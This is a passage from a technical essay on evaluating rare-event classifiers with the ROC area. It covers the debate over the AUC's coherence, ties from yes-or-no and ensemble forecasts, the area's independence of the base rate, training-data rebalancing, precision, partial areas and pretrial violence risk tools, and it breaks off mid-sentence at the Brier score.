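Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accepted Hand's algebra but rejected his premise that users choose the best threshold for their costs. Users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on past data may not be the best on new data. They instead considered a user who picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, and they assumed that every value of $c$ is equally likely and independent of the threshold. Neither assumption depends on the model.

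The expected cost follows from two possibilities. If the chosen case is an event, the hit rate is one half on average, since the case is equally likely to rank anywhere among the events, and the false-alarm rate is $1-\text{AUC}$. If the chosen case is a non-event, the hit rate is the AUC on average and the false-alarm rate is one half. They scale the costs so that both kinds of error cost 1 on average, which makes the expected cost the same as the expected error rate:

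$$\text{expected loss}=2\pi_0\pi_1(1-\text{AUC})+\frac{\pi_0^2+\pi_1^2}{2}.$$

The loss falls in a straight line as the AUC rises, and the weights are the same for every model. That answers the charge of incoherence. For rare events, though, the formula has a striking consequence. At a 1% base rate it becomes

$$\text{expected loss}=0.0198\,(1-\text{AUC})+0.4901.$$

The expected loss is 0.500 for random scores, 0.492 for the item-day model, which has an AUC of 0.92, and 0.490 for a perfect model. Even a perfect model lowers the loss by only about 0.01 because a randomly chosen threshold flags half of the item-days on average. Almost all item-days have no demand, so the user is wrong about half the time however good the model is.

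Flach and colleagues also give a version that weights the two classes equally. Its expected loss is $(1-\text{AUC})/2+1/4$, which falls from 0.5 to 0.25 as the AUC rises from 0.5 to 1, whatever the base rate. This loss equals one minus the balanced accuracy (the mean of the hit rate and one minus the false-alarm rate) averaged over the thresholds. They prefer this version and object that the H-measure depends on the share of events. They also point out that the H-measure is a variant of an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, and that its Beta distribution is no less arbitrary than a uniform one.

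The same researchers then asked which measure suits which way of setting thresholds. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, compared two models on one data set: a naive Bayes model, which combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent, and a decision tree. Naive Bayes had the higher AUC, 0.79 against 0.67. Its expected loss depended on how the user set the threshold:

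| How the user sets the threshold | Loss, naive Bayes | Loss, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always at a score of 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the score that matches the costs | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share flagged matches the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Naive Bayes ranked the cases better, but its scores were poor probability estimates. It was the better model only for a user who ignored the scores' values and flagged a chosen share of the cases, starting with the highest scores. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend the AUC for this situation. But their rule for matching the share to the costs doesn't suit rare events, because if both types of error cost the same, the user would flag half of all cases, even if only 1% are events.

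### Incoherent or inappropriate

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate …*, conceded part of the argument. They distinguished two kinds of decision. In one, the user judges each case by its own probability, for example by treating every patient whose risk exceeds 10%. They still considered the AUC incoherent for such decisions, because a probability of 10% should mean the same thing whichever model produced it. They also showed that the problem arises even without reference to costs.

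In the other kind of decision, the user can handle only a certain share of the cases, as when a bank has enough staff to investigate a fixed number of transactions. The threshold then depends on how the other cases score and can reasonably differ between models. If the share isn't known yet, the AUC is a coherent average over the possible shares. But it treats flagging almost no cases and flagging almost all of them as equally likely, which they considered unrealistic. They concluded that the AUC is either incoherent or inappropriate.

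Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) returned to the subject in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, which they wrote to answer questions from users. They agree that Flach's interpretation is correct, but object that equal weights are not a neutral way to express ignorance. Their example is Stoneman syndrome, which affects about one person in two million. Someone screening for it may not know how many people to flag, but certainly won't flag 90% of the population. They add that if the threshold doesn't respond to the costs, there is little reason to average over thresholds, because a single threshold gives the lowest expected cost.

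Recent work has largely kept the distinction between the two kinds of decision. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) recommends the AUC when decisions compete for a limited resource, such as intensive-care beds, and the amount available is unknown or varies. When each decision is made independently, it recommends averaging the cost over the range of thresholds that users might plausibly choose.

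They illustrate this with models of breast cancer risk. Guidelines differ on whether to offer a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Of four models, the one they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind had the lowest average cost between 1.66% and 3%, even though its AUC was 0.591 and the highest AUC was 0.606. Over the full range of thresholds, it had the highest average cost.

Hand now stresses the choice of problem more than the choice of formula. In *Selecting a classification performance measure*, Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) warn that any measure that averages over thresholds, including the AUC and the H-measure, may rank models differently from how they perform at the threshold someone eventually uses. They see a place for such measures when someone must choose a model before the threshold is known. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) counts the H-measure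 among the few measures that rank models consistently with the total cost of their errors, though with limitations.

Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about which thresholds people will use, and for rare events Hand has the stronger case. A planner who checks the most promising items each morning flags a share of the cases from the top, as the defence of the AUC requires. But that planner may check 100 or 300 item-days out of 10,000, and will never check 9,000. The hit rate at a realistic workload is therefore more informative than the average over all workloads. The partial area, which covers only part of the curve, and net benefit, which weighs hits against false alarms at a chosen threshold, also narrow the range of thresholds.

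### Calculating the area from yes-or-no forecasts

The AUC is free of a threshold only if the calculation starts from the scores. If someone first converts them into yes-or-no forecasts, the ROC curve has a single corner, at the false-alarm rate $F$ and hit rate $H$ of the chosen threshold. Straight lines join the corner to the two ends of the chart. Adding the triangle on the left to the trapezoid on the right gives

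$$\text{area}=\frac{FH}{2}+\frac{(1-F)(1+H)}{2}=\frac{1+H-F}{2}.$$

When a ROC curve is drawn from a single threshold, the area under it equals the balanced accuracy at that threshold. It also equals Peirce's score, $H-F$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1. Finley's tornado forecasts, with a Peirce score of 0.523, have an area of 0.76.

Counting pairs gives the same result, with a pair counted as a tie when the forecaster flags both the event and the non-event, or neither. The model may have ranked the two cases in a tied pair correctly, but converting its output to yes or no discards that ranking.

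In the item-day example, conversion lowers the area from 0.92 to a value that depends on the cut:

| Cut | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (midway between the two means) | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0.84 |
| 2 (the mean for events) | 50.0% | 2.3% | 0.74 |
| 2.5 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 0.65 |
| 3.3 (a probability of 0.5) | 9.7% | 0.05% | 0.55 |

The best cut is midway between the means, so the area can't exceed 0.84. Many models default to a cut at a probability of 0.5, which a study of intermittent demand also used. That cut makes a good model look hardly better than chance.

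The error is easy to make because software that calculates the AUC usually accepts a column of zeros and ones in place of scores. If one researcher calculates the area from scores and another from yes-or-no forecasts, the worse model may appear to have the higher AUC.

### Ensemble forecasts and the missing part of the curve

Weather forecasters face a milder form of the same problem. They often run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and take the share of runs that predict an event as its probability. With 50 runs, or ensemble members, only 51 probabilities are possible: 0, 2%, 4% and so on. For a rare event, most cases get a probability of zero, so they tie. The ROC curve then has a cluster of points near the bottom left and one long straight line to the top right.

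*On the ROC area of ensemble forecasts for rare events* (Ben Bouallègue and Richardson, 2021) gives the rule of thumb that, if the probabilities are roughly calibrated, about half of the curve is missing when the base rate is one divided by the number of ensemble members, or 2% for 50 members. The item-day model would also lose part of its curve if it gave a score of zero to every day with less than a 2% chance of demand and left the other scores alone, and its AUC would fall from 0.92 to 0.84.

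To see how much this matters in practice, they examined a year of rain forecasts from the 50-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The event was more than 50 mm of rain in a day, which happened in about 1% of cases. They calculated the area both by joining the actual points with straight lines and by fitting a smooth curve based on normal distributions.

Forecasts made one day ahead had a larger area than forecasts made five days ahead, by 4.8% with straight lines and 4.2% with the fitted curve, reflecting a real difference in skill. The next test added random variation to each member of the five-day forecasts, to allow for differences in rainfall within each square of the model's grid. It used the same recipe for every forecast, so the variation added no information about which days would be wet. The fitted area didn't change, but the straight-line area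 rose by 4.5%, almost as much as the 4.8% gained by forecasting four days later. Drawing two random values per member, to make 100 members, raised the straight-line gain to 7.9%, again with no change in the fitted area.

The added variation helped because more members exceeded 50 mm, so fewer cases tied at zero. The straight-line area could also be larger for the worse forecast. For predicting rain above 50 mm, the probability of more than 20 mm had a larger straight-line area than the probability of more than 50 mm, although its fitted area was slightly smaller.

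They broke the ties with information already in the ensemble. Even if no member predicts more than 50 mm, the average rainfall across the members still indicates whether the day is likely to be dry or very wet. They used this average to divide the zero-probability cases into 14 groups and kept the order of the other cases. The points then covered the whole curve, and the straight-line area came close to the fitted area for the original forecasts.

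The straight-line area isn't a mistake in itself. Glahn argued that users who receive only a few fixed probabilities can't tell the tied cases apart. Ben Bouallègue and Richardson accordingly use the straight-line area to measure the forecasts as issued and the fitted area to measure what the system could achieve. They recommend calculating both, and using the same scores and the same number of probability levels when comparing the skill of systems.

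The choice of method matters most when events are rarest. Across regions, seasons and amounts of rain, the straight-line area dropped once the base rate fell below about 3%, while the fitted area and the area with ties broken rose slightly. The fitted area was also the most uncertain of the three for rare events, because it extrapolates most of the curve from a few points in one corner. Breaking the ties gave steadier estimates and a finer ranking that forecasters can act on.

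## Why the area does not depend on how common the event is

Bradley, and later Rožanec and Mladenić, also valued the AUC because it doesn't change with the base rate. The proof is short, but it relies on a condition that may well fail between a busy year and a quiet one, so a planner who tests a model in a busy year can't count on the same AUC in a quiet one.

### The proof

Let $Y$ be 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event, and let $S$ be the score. At threshold $t$ the two coordinates of the ROC curve are

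$$H(t)=P(S>t\mid Y=1),\qquad F(t)=P(S>t\mid Y=0).$$

The true positive rate and the false positive rate are each probabilities within a single class. Neither depends on the base rate, $P(Y=1)$, so changing the base rate alone leaves every point of the curve, and therefore the area, unchanged. Van Amsterdam (2024) states this as a theorem in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. The theorem requires both classes to be present, because otherwise one of the rates is undefined.

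Counting pairs leads to the same conclusion, because dividing by the total number of pairs cancels the effect of having more events or more non-events.

The ten forecasts with outcomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 make this concrete. Replace each of the seven non-events with ten copies of itself, and set the threshold just above the fourth-ranked forecast, so that it flags everything ranked higher:

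| | Original | Non-events copied |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 3 | 3 |
| Non-events | 7 | 70 |
| Base rate | 30% | 4.1% |
| Pairs in the right order | 17 of 21 | 170 of 210 |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hit rate | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| False-alarm rate | 1/7 | 10/70 |
| Precision | 2/3 | 2/12 |

Precision falls from 2/3 to 1/6 because it compares flagged events with flagged non-events, and there are now ten times as many of the latter. In terms of odds,

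$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{H}{F}.$$

The ROC curve contains the second factor on the right and omits the first. Anyone who knows the base rate can put it back.

### A simulation and a test on antibodies

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, disputed the common belief that a shortage of events inflates the AUC. They simulated three models. In all three, scores for non-events came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Scores for events had the same variance and a mean of 0.5 for the worst model, 1 for the middle one and 1.5 for the best. Each data set had 10,000 cases, with one event for every 1, 9 or 99 non-events, and they repeated each combination of model and ratio 1,000 times.

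The median AUC of each model was the same at all three ratios, but the precision–recall area changed drastically. The normal formula gives AUCs of 0.64, 0.76 and 0.86 for the three models. Individual estimates of the AUC vary more when only 100 of the 10,000 cases are events.

They also simulated two models with equal AUCs of 0.8 but differently shaped curves. At false-alarm rates below 10%, their score distributions imply average hit rates of 45% and 18%. The area under this part of the curve differed between the models, but it also stayed constant across the ratios. The points on the curve do not depend on the base rate, so the area under any part of the curve does not either.

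These results were guaranteed, because Richardson and colleagues drew the scores from the same distributions at every ratio. Their case study started from real data on which parts of an antibody bind to its target, with about 2.3 non-events for each event. They scored the data with an existing model called Paragraph, then added or removed non-events at random. The AUC stayed the same on average, as did the part of the area at false-alarm rates below 10%. When they instead added copies of the lowest-scoring non-event, the AUC rose, because the extra cases were easy to distinguish from events.

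Paragraph's AUC was 0.89, only 0.02 above that of a simple method based on how often each position binds. Its AUC was the same after random resampling to equal numbers of events and non-events, so the imbalance was not the reason the difference was so small.

### The condition

The AUC is the same in two populations if events have the same score distribution in both, and so do non-events. That is, $P(S\le s\mid Y=y)$ has the same value in both populations for every score $s$ and for both values of $y$. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The distributions can also differ in ways whose effects on the AUC cancel out, but such cancellation should not be relied on.

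Randomly dropping cases from one class meets the condition. Suppose a planner has 10,000 item-days, 100 of them with demand, and keeps those 100 plus a random 100 of the other 9,900. The expected AUC is still 0.92, although half the cases are now events. Precision at a threshold of 2 rises from 18% to 96%, so the planner has to correct it using the true base rate.

Medical researchers do much the same in case-control studies, where they recruit people with a disease and a comparison group without it. Richardson and colleagues give the example of a researcher with 100 patients who needs healthy volunteers. If the volunteers come from the same healthy population, their scores follow the same distribution whether the researcher recruits 100 or 10,000. The way non-events are selected matters more than their number, because if the planner chose empty days that closely resembled the days with demand,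 those non-events would tend to score higher than usual and the AUC would fall.

Redefining the event can change the AUC because it can change how scores are distributed among events and non-events. Suppose the planner switches from daily to weekly forecasts of whether an item will have any demand, and scores each week by its highest daily score. If the days are independent, the base rate rises from 1% to about 7%. The AUC falls from 0.92 to about 0.8, because a week without orders gets a misleadingly high score if any of its seven daily scores is misleadingly high. With a different model the AUC could rise, for example if the inputs show that a customer will order soon but not on which day.

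In an earlier simulation by Cook and Ramadas, the AUC appeared to grow as events became rarer. Richardson and colleagues found that a redefinition of this kind caused the effect. The simulation gave each case a continuous outcome and counted only the top few per cent as events. Making events rarer therefore also made them more extreme, and extreme cases are easier to tell from the rest.

### Webb and Ting's objection

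The harder cases arise when the definition of the event stays fixed but the world changes. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argued that people should not expect ROC curves to predict performance at a new base rate when the inputs cause the outcome, or when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates.

They illustrated the first with a golfer who plays only when free and when the weather is pleasant. Suppose that these two things are independent and that a model looks only at the weather. Every golfing day is pleasant, so the hit rate is always 100%. The false-alarm rate is the share of pleasant days among those without golf:

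| | Pleasant days | Free days | Base rate | False-alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% | 0.83 |
| Better weather | 80% | 50% | 40% | 67% | 0.67 |
| More free time | 50% | 80% | 40% | 17% | 0.92 |

The base rate rises from 25% to 40% in both of the later rows, but the AUC falls in one and rises in the other. Knowing how the base rate changed is therefore not enough to predict whether the AUC will rise or fall.

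Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accepted this but said that it applies mainly where the inputs cause the outcome. In many problems, the outcome causes the inputs. An infection, for example, causes fever and coughing. During an epidemic more people are infected, but each infected person has the same symptoms as before. In a factory that coats fluorescent tubes, ageing heating elements produce more faulty coatings, but the faults look the same in the tests. In such cases the base rate can change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Fawcett and Flach added that ROC curves are useful when nobody knows the eventual base rate, since a researcher can collect events and non-events separately and see how a model would perform at any mixture of the two.

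The AUC can change when the mix of subclasses within the event changes. Fraudulent phone accounts, for example, may belong to several kinds of fraudster who behave differently. The overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for each kind of fraud against all legitimate accounts, weighted by each kind's share of the frauds. If obvious frauds have an AUC of 0.95 and subtle ones 0.65, an even mixture has an AUC of 0.80. If subtle frauds grow to four fifths of the total, the AUC falls to 0.71, although the model detects each kind as well as before.

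*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that if only the base rate changes within each group of people, each group's ROC curve and AUC stay the same. The proof does not extend to the AUC for all groups combined, because each group's share of the events and non-events can change.

Fawcett and Flach's examples (an infection, a faulty coating, a defrauded account) all concern detecting something that has already happened. Forecasts of future events are usually more like the golf example. For example, a customer's production plans and falling stocks lead to an order, and if orders become more frequent, it is often because those inputs have changed. Webb and Ting's objection is therefore stronger for forecasting than the reply suggests.

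### Diagnosis and prognosis

Van Amsterdam applies the same distinction to medicine. A diagnosis usually infers a cause, the disease, from its effects, while a prognosis predicts a later outcome from its causes. In his simulated diagnoses, test results for patients with and without the disease followed normal distributions with means one standard deviation apart. The AUC was the same whether 20%, 33% or 50% of patients had the disease.

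For prognosis he varied the distribution of patients' risks. The effect on the AUC has a simple formula if the model states each risk correctly. Pick two patients at random, with risks $P$ and $P'$. The chance that only the higher-risk patient has the event, minus the chance that only the lower-risk patient does, is $|P-P'|$. The chance that exactly one of them has it is $2\pi(1-\pi)$ on average. Dividing the average of the first by the second gives the Gini coefficient, so

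$$\text{AUC}=\frac12+\frac{E|P-P'|}{4\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

Applied to his three settings, this gives:

| Setting | Average risk | Average difference between two patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 9% | 6.5 points | 0.70 |
| General practice | 33% | 13.3 points | 0.65 |
| Hospital | 33% | 9.6 points | 0.61 |

The last two settings have the same base rate but different AUCs, because the hospital patients are more alike. The model is perfectly calibrated in all three settings, so a lower AUC doesn't mean it has got worse.

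To see whether real models behave this way, van Amsterdam reanalysed a published review of models for cardiovascular disease, using 1,170 studies that had tested 342 models on new patients. The variance of the relative change in AUC between the original study and the later test was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. That fits the theory, but only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models. He also notes that the hit rates and false-alarm rates of diagnostic tests vary with how common the disease is, partly because some of the inputs, such as age, are causes of disease rather than symptoms.

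### When every case becomes more likely

The AUC of a rare-event forecast is nearly constant when the odds of the event change by the same factor for every case, even if the inputs cause the outcome. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studies models that predict whether borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance. The simplest way to represent this is to raise the intercept $\alpha$ in a logistic model where the log-odds of early repayment are $\alpha+\beta\theta$ and $\theta$ is a loan's score. This multiplies the odds for every loan by the same factor.

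Let $f(\theta)$ be the distribution of scores over all loans. The scores of events are distributed in proportion to $f(\theta)$ times the probability of early repayment, which is approximately $e^{\alpha}e^{\beta\theta}$ when it is small. The factor $e^{\alpha}$ is the same for every loan, so it cancels when the distribution is scaled to add up to one. Nearly all loans are non-events, so the scores of non-events have almost the distribution $f(\theta)$. Neither distribution then depends on $\alpha$, so the AUC depends only on the slope $\beta$ and the mixture of loans.

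In an exploratory calculation on 200,000 loans with a slope of 1, Xu raised the intercept from −1.22 to +0.51, which multiplies the odds by 5.6. The attainable AUC, which is the AUC the scores would have if the logistic model were exactly right, changed by only 0.0034.

The cancellation is approximate and weakens as events become more common. If the log-odds across all cases are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the AUC is 0.91 at a base rate of 1% and 0.86 at 50%. Even a small change can trigger an automatic monitor. When Xu raised the intercept by 1.2 in a simulation, the AUC fell by 0.006 to 0.007. A rule based on the old intercept never raised an alarm with 2,000 loans a month but always did with 50,000.

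The calculation also assumes a fixed mix of loans, but the mix changes in real portfolios. Xu took the actual loans and number of early repayments in each month from 2004 to 2015, then simulated which loans would be repaid early if the slope never changed. For a model retrained every year, this simulation reproduced 78% of the variance in the monthly AUC, with a 95% interval from 57% to 100%. Most of the variation in the AUC could therefore have come from chance and changes in the portfolio, without any change in how scores related to repayment.

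### Rebalancing the training data

So far the model has stayed fixed while the test cases changed. Many developers also change the balance of events and non-events in the training data, hoping that the model will give more weight to rare events. They may discard non-events at random (undersampling), duplicate events (oversampling), or create artificial events by interpolating between real ones, most often with a method called SMOTE. The invariance of the AUC does not apply to these changes, because training on different data produces a different model with different scores.

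Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, work out when the ranking should change. Let $L(x)$ be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the inputs $x$ are among events than among non-events. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(Y=1\mid x)=\frac{\pi L(x)}{1-\pi+\pi L(x)}.$$

This increases with $L(x)$ whatever the value of $\pi$. A model that can represent the true probabilities, and has enough data to learn them, therefore ranks cases in the same order whatever the proportion of events in its training data. The probabilities do change. In the item-day example, a score of 2 means a 7% chance of demand, but a model trained on equal numbers of events and non-events would give 88%.

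If the model is too simple to represent the truth, it fits some cases better than others, and the balance of the training data influences which ones. Rebalancing can therefore improve or worsen the ranking. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, adding artificial events to the training data of such models sometimes improved the ranking, but adding more did not always improve it further.

In practice, the gains from rebalancing have usually been small or absent. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated logistic regression with base rates of 30%, 10% and 1%, running each of 24 scenarios 2,000 times. Rebalancing never raised the median AUC. Undersampling often reduced the AUC, especially for the rarest events. It discards most of the data, and would leave 200 of the 10,000 item-days.

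In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on ten medical data sets covering 605,842 patients, with several types of model. They rebalanced only the training data. The AUC fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, cites a comparison of 1,566 models built on four health databases, in which random oversampling and undersampling generally did not raise the AUC either.

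However, *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) reports that SMOTE improved discrimination in models made of many decision trees, tested on five data sets with between 1.9 and 70 non-events per event. The improvement typically outweighed a small loss of calibration. The theory of Ma and colleagues allows for both outcomes, so a developer considering rebalancing should compare the AUC with and without it on untouched test data.

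SMOTE is a poor way to change the balance of the test data, although Richardson and colleagues suggest it for that purpose. Liu points out that it distorts the distribution of inputs within the event class as well as changing the number of events. Artificial events may therefore score differently from real ones, which would break the condition that keeps the AUC constant. Drawing real cases at random from each class avoids this problem.

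## What the area leaves out when events are rare: false alarms, probabilities and costs

A planner who flags days with likely demand must act on each flag, such as by moving stock or phoning a customer, so it matters how many of the flags are right. The AUC doesn't measure this because it compares events with non-events without regard to how many there are of each, which is also why it can stay constant when events become rarer.

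### Precision and the base rate

With base rate $\pi$, hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$, flagged events make up a share $\pi H$ of all cases and flagged non-events a share $(1-\pi)F$. By Bayes' rule, therefore,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi H}{\pi H+(1-\pi)F}.$$

In the example of 10,000 item-days, a threshold of 1, midway between the two means, gives a hit rate of 84.1% and a false-alarm rate of 15.9%. The model finds 84 of the 100 days with demand but raises about 1,570 false alarms, so only 5% of its flags are right. The same threshold looks much better when demand is more common:

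| Base rate | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,207 | 793 | 84% |
| 10% | 841 | 1,428 | 37% |
| 1% | 84 | 1,571 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,585 | 0.5% |

The AUC is 0.92 in every row. Raising the threshold to 2.5 at the 1% base rate leaves 31 hits and about 61 false alarms, for a precision of 33%. The planner misses 53 more orders but avoids about 1,500 false alarms.

### The far left of the curve

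For at least half the flags to be right, flagged non-events can't outnumber flagged events. Since the hit rate is at most 1, this requires

$$F\le\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

At a 1% base rate, most flags can be right only if the false-alarm rate is below 1/99, which is about the first hundredth of the horizontal axis. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5, the model raises 4,950 false alarms, and its precision is at most 2% even if it catches every order. Yet half the axis covers false-alarm rates above 0.5.

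One remedy is to measure only the part of the area that a user could use. The partial area up to a false-alarm rate of $b$ is

$$\text{pAUC}(b)=\int_0^b H(F)\,dF.$$

McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, showed how to estimate such areas and their sampling error. The raw number is hard to read because its maximum is $b$, and random scores get $b^2/2$. McClish's rescaling restores the familiar values of 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones:

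$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{\text{pAUC}(b)-b^2/2}{b-b^2/2}\right).$$

For the item-day model the results are:

| Highest false-alarm rate included | Partial area | Average hit rate | Rescaled area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.92 | 92% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.059 | 59% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 0.0026 | 26% | 0.63 |

All three rows describe the same model, so rescaled areas are comparable only if they use the same limit. The choice of limit can also change which model scores higher. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, compared ways of predicting which of 141 patients would do badly after bleeding around the brain. To keep false alarms low, they looked at false-alarm rates up to 10%. In that range, a standard neurological scale had a partial area of 0.031 (0.64 after rescaling) and a blood protein had 0.030. But over the part of the curve with hit rates above 90%, the scale did significantly better.

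Comparing two ROC curves at a single false-alarm rate can give a different result from comparing them over a range. McClish reanalysed data from one reader who rated brain scans with and without seeing the patients' clinical history. According to *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, the two curves differed significantly at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

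The partial area also depends on fewer cases. With a limit of 1%, only the 99 highest-scoring of the 9,900 non-events in the item-day data affect the result. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial areas may lack the statistical power to detect real differences. In the study by Robin and colleagues, the 95% interval for the neurological scale's partial area ran from 0.016 to 0.050, which is 0.56 to 0.74 after rescaling.

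### Predicting rare violence

Courts in the United States use risk scores when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, argues that these tools can't reliably identify people who will be violent, because violence is too rare. In most jurisdictions, police re-arrest only 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before their trial. Rearranging the precision formula shows what a flag must achieve to reach a precision of $\alpha$:

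$$\frac{H}{F}\ge\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio of the flag, which is the probability that the tool flags an event divided by the probability that it flags a non-event.

| Base rate | Ratio for 25% precision | Ratio for 50% | Ratio for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32 | 97 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

Pollanen puts the ratios of existing tools between 2 and 6. In data on 4,743 people from Broward County, Florida, a tool called COMPAS flagged 39.6% of those who were later arrested for violence and 9.2% of the rest, a ratio of 4.3. The base rate was fairly high, at 17.3%, because violence was defined broadly, and 47% of the people flagged were later arrested for it. At a base rate of 3%, the same ratio would reduce this precision to 12%.

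For a tool with an AUC of 0.70, he also gives approximate precisions of 70% when half of defendants reoffend, 25% when a tenth do and 10% when 3% do. If the ratio of the flag's true positive rate to its false positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall further, from 70% to 21% and then 7%, so his figures imply a stricter threshold at the lower base rates.

The inequality is correct for any flag, but it applies to one threshold at a time, not to the whole score. A stricter threshold usually raises the ratio. In the item-day example, the ratio is 5 at a threshold of 1, 22 at 2 and 50 at 2.5. It reaches the required 99 at about 2.9, where the model catches 18 orders and raises 18 false alarms. The "wall" therefore limits how many events a user can catch at a given precision.

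Pollanen concedes this for the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool with an AUC for violence of 0.64 to 0.66. An extreme threshold could push its precision above 50%, but it would flag very few people and miss most of the violence. A rough calculation supports him. If the scores of violent and nonviolent defendants followed normal distributions with equal variances and an AUC of 0.66, reaching 50% precision at a 3% base rate would mean catching about one violent defendant in 50 million. Real scores won't follow normal curves that far out, and a tool that adds up points has a maximum score, which limits how strict the threshold can be. Still, no plausible change to the curves would make such a tool useful for this purpose.

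His base rates come from defendants whom judges released, who are probably less dangerous than those detained. Including the detained defendants would therefore probably raise the base rate and lower the ratio the tools need, so his analysis is biased against the tools, not conservative as he says. But even if the base rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the tools would still need a ratio of about 16, which they don't reach.

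The 50% standard is easier to dispute. Pollanen borrows it from the legal test of "more likely than not" and doesn't claim that the law requires it for detention. A precision of 12% might justify offering someone support, but it is a weak reason to jail them. Precision is also an average over all flagged cases. At the item-day threshold of 2.9, half the flags are right, but a day that barely reaches the threshold has a 31% chance of demand. Similarly, a judge who sees only "high risk" can't tell a borderline case from an extreme one.

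False-alarm rates can also differ between groups with the same base rate. Pollanen gives a calculated example in which heavy policing leaves more people with arrests and other recorded risk factors, including people who will not be violent. Both groups have a 3% base rate and a 62.4% hit rate. The false-alarm rate is 1.1% in one group, which gives a precision of 64%, and 14.8% in the other, which gives a precision of 11%.

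### From one in a hundred to one in a million

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, studies even rarer events, such as defaults by very safe borrowers, with base rates from 1 in 100 down to 1 in a million. He argues that the AUC "saturates near unity" as events become rarer, so it can no longer be used to distinguish good models from better ones.

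His simulation doesn't support this. It draws scores for events and non-events from the same two distributions at every base rate, so the underlying AUC stays constant. The distributions for his "moderate" model imply an AUC of 0.976 (he puts it at about 0.90), and those for his "strong" model imply 0.99996. Estimates for the moderate model range from 0.879 to 0.999, but with only 20 or 100 events in each sample, chance alone produces a wide spread. He also left out the AUC for samples of a million or more cases. Going by his stated sample sizes, that excludes every base rate below 1 in 1,000, where saturation should have been clearest.

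Both models have high AUCs because their scores separate the classes well. A lower base rate doesn't by itself push the AUC towards 1. Nikolopoulos is right, though, that such high values leave little room to compare models, and that a small difference in false-alarm rate matters more when non-events vastly outnumber events.

His main complaint concerns measures that people use to choose a threshold. One is the F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate. For his moderate model, the threshold with the best F1 score rose from 0.55 to 0.99 as events became rarer. He proposes a family of measures whose best threshold does not move, the simplest being

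$$M=\frac{H}{\alpha F+1-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the user minds false alarms. The formula doesn't contain the base rate, so the threshold that maximizes it depends only on $\alpha$ and the ROC curve.

Whether the threshold should stay the same as events become rarer depends on the costs of misses and false alarms. If those costs are fixed, false alarms come to account for most of the total cost at any given threshold, so a sensible user raises it. Nikolopoulos instead assumes that the cost of a miss grows in proportion to $1/\pi$, which nearly offsets the increasing rarity, so the best threshold hardly moves. Under this assumption, missing a one-in-a-million event costs 10,000 times as much as missing a one-in-a-hundred event. That may be reasonable when comparing a bank's collapse with a late payment, but a spare part doesn't become more valuable just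 because it is ordered less often.

In the item-day example, the best threshold for $\alpha=0.5$ is about 0.84, where the model catches 88 orders and raises nearly 2,000 false alarms. If events were one in a million and the model had the same hit and false-alarm rates at that threshold, it would raise nearly 230,000 false alarms for each event it caught. Few organizations could act on such alarms, even if the threshold were stable.

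### Scoring the probabilities

A planner who always checks the 100 highest-scoring item-days needs only a ranking, but one who judges each item-day separately needs a well-calibrated probability and the relative costs of a miss and a false alarm.

The Brier score measures the quality of a probability by squaring its distance from the outcome. For a stated probability $x$ and an outcome $y$, which is 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event,

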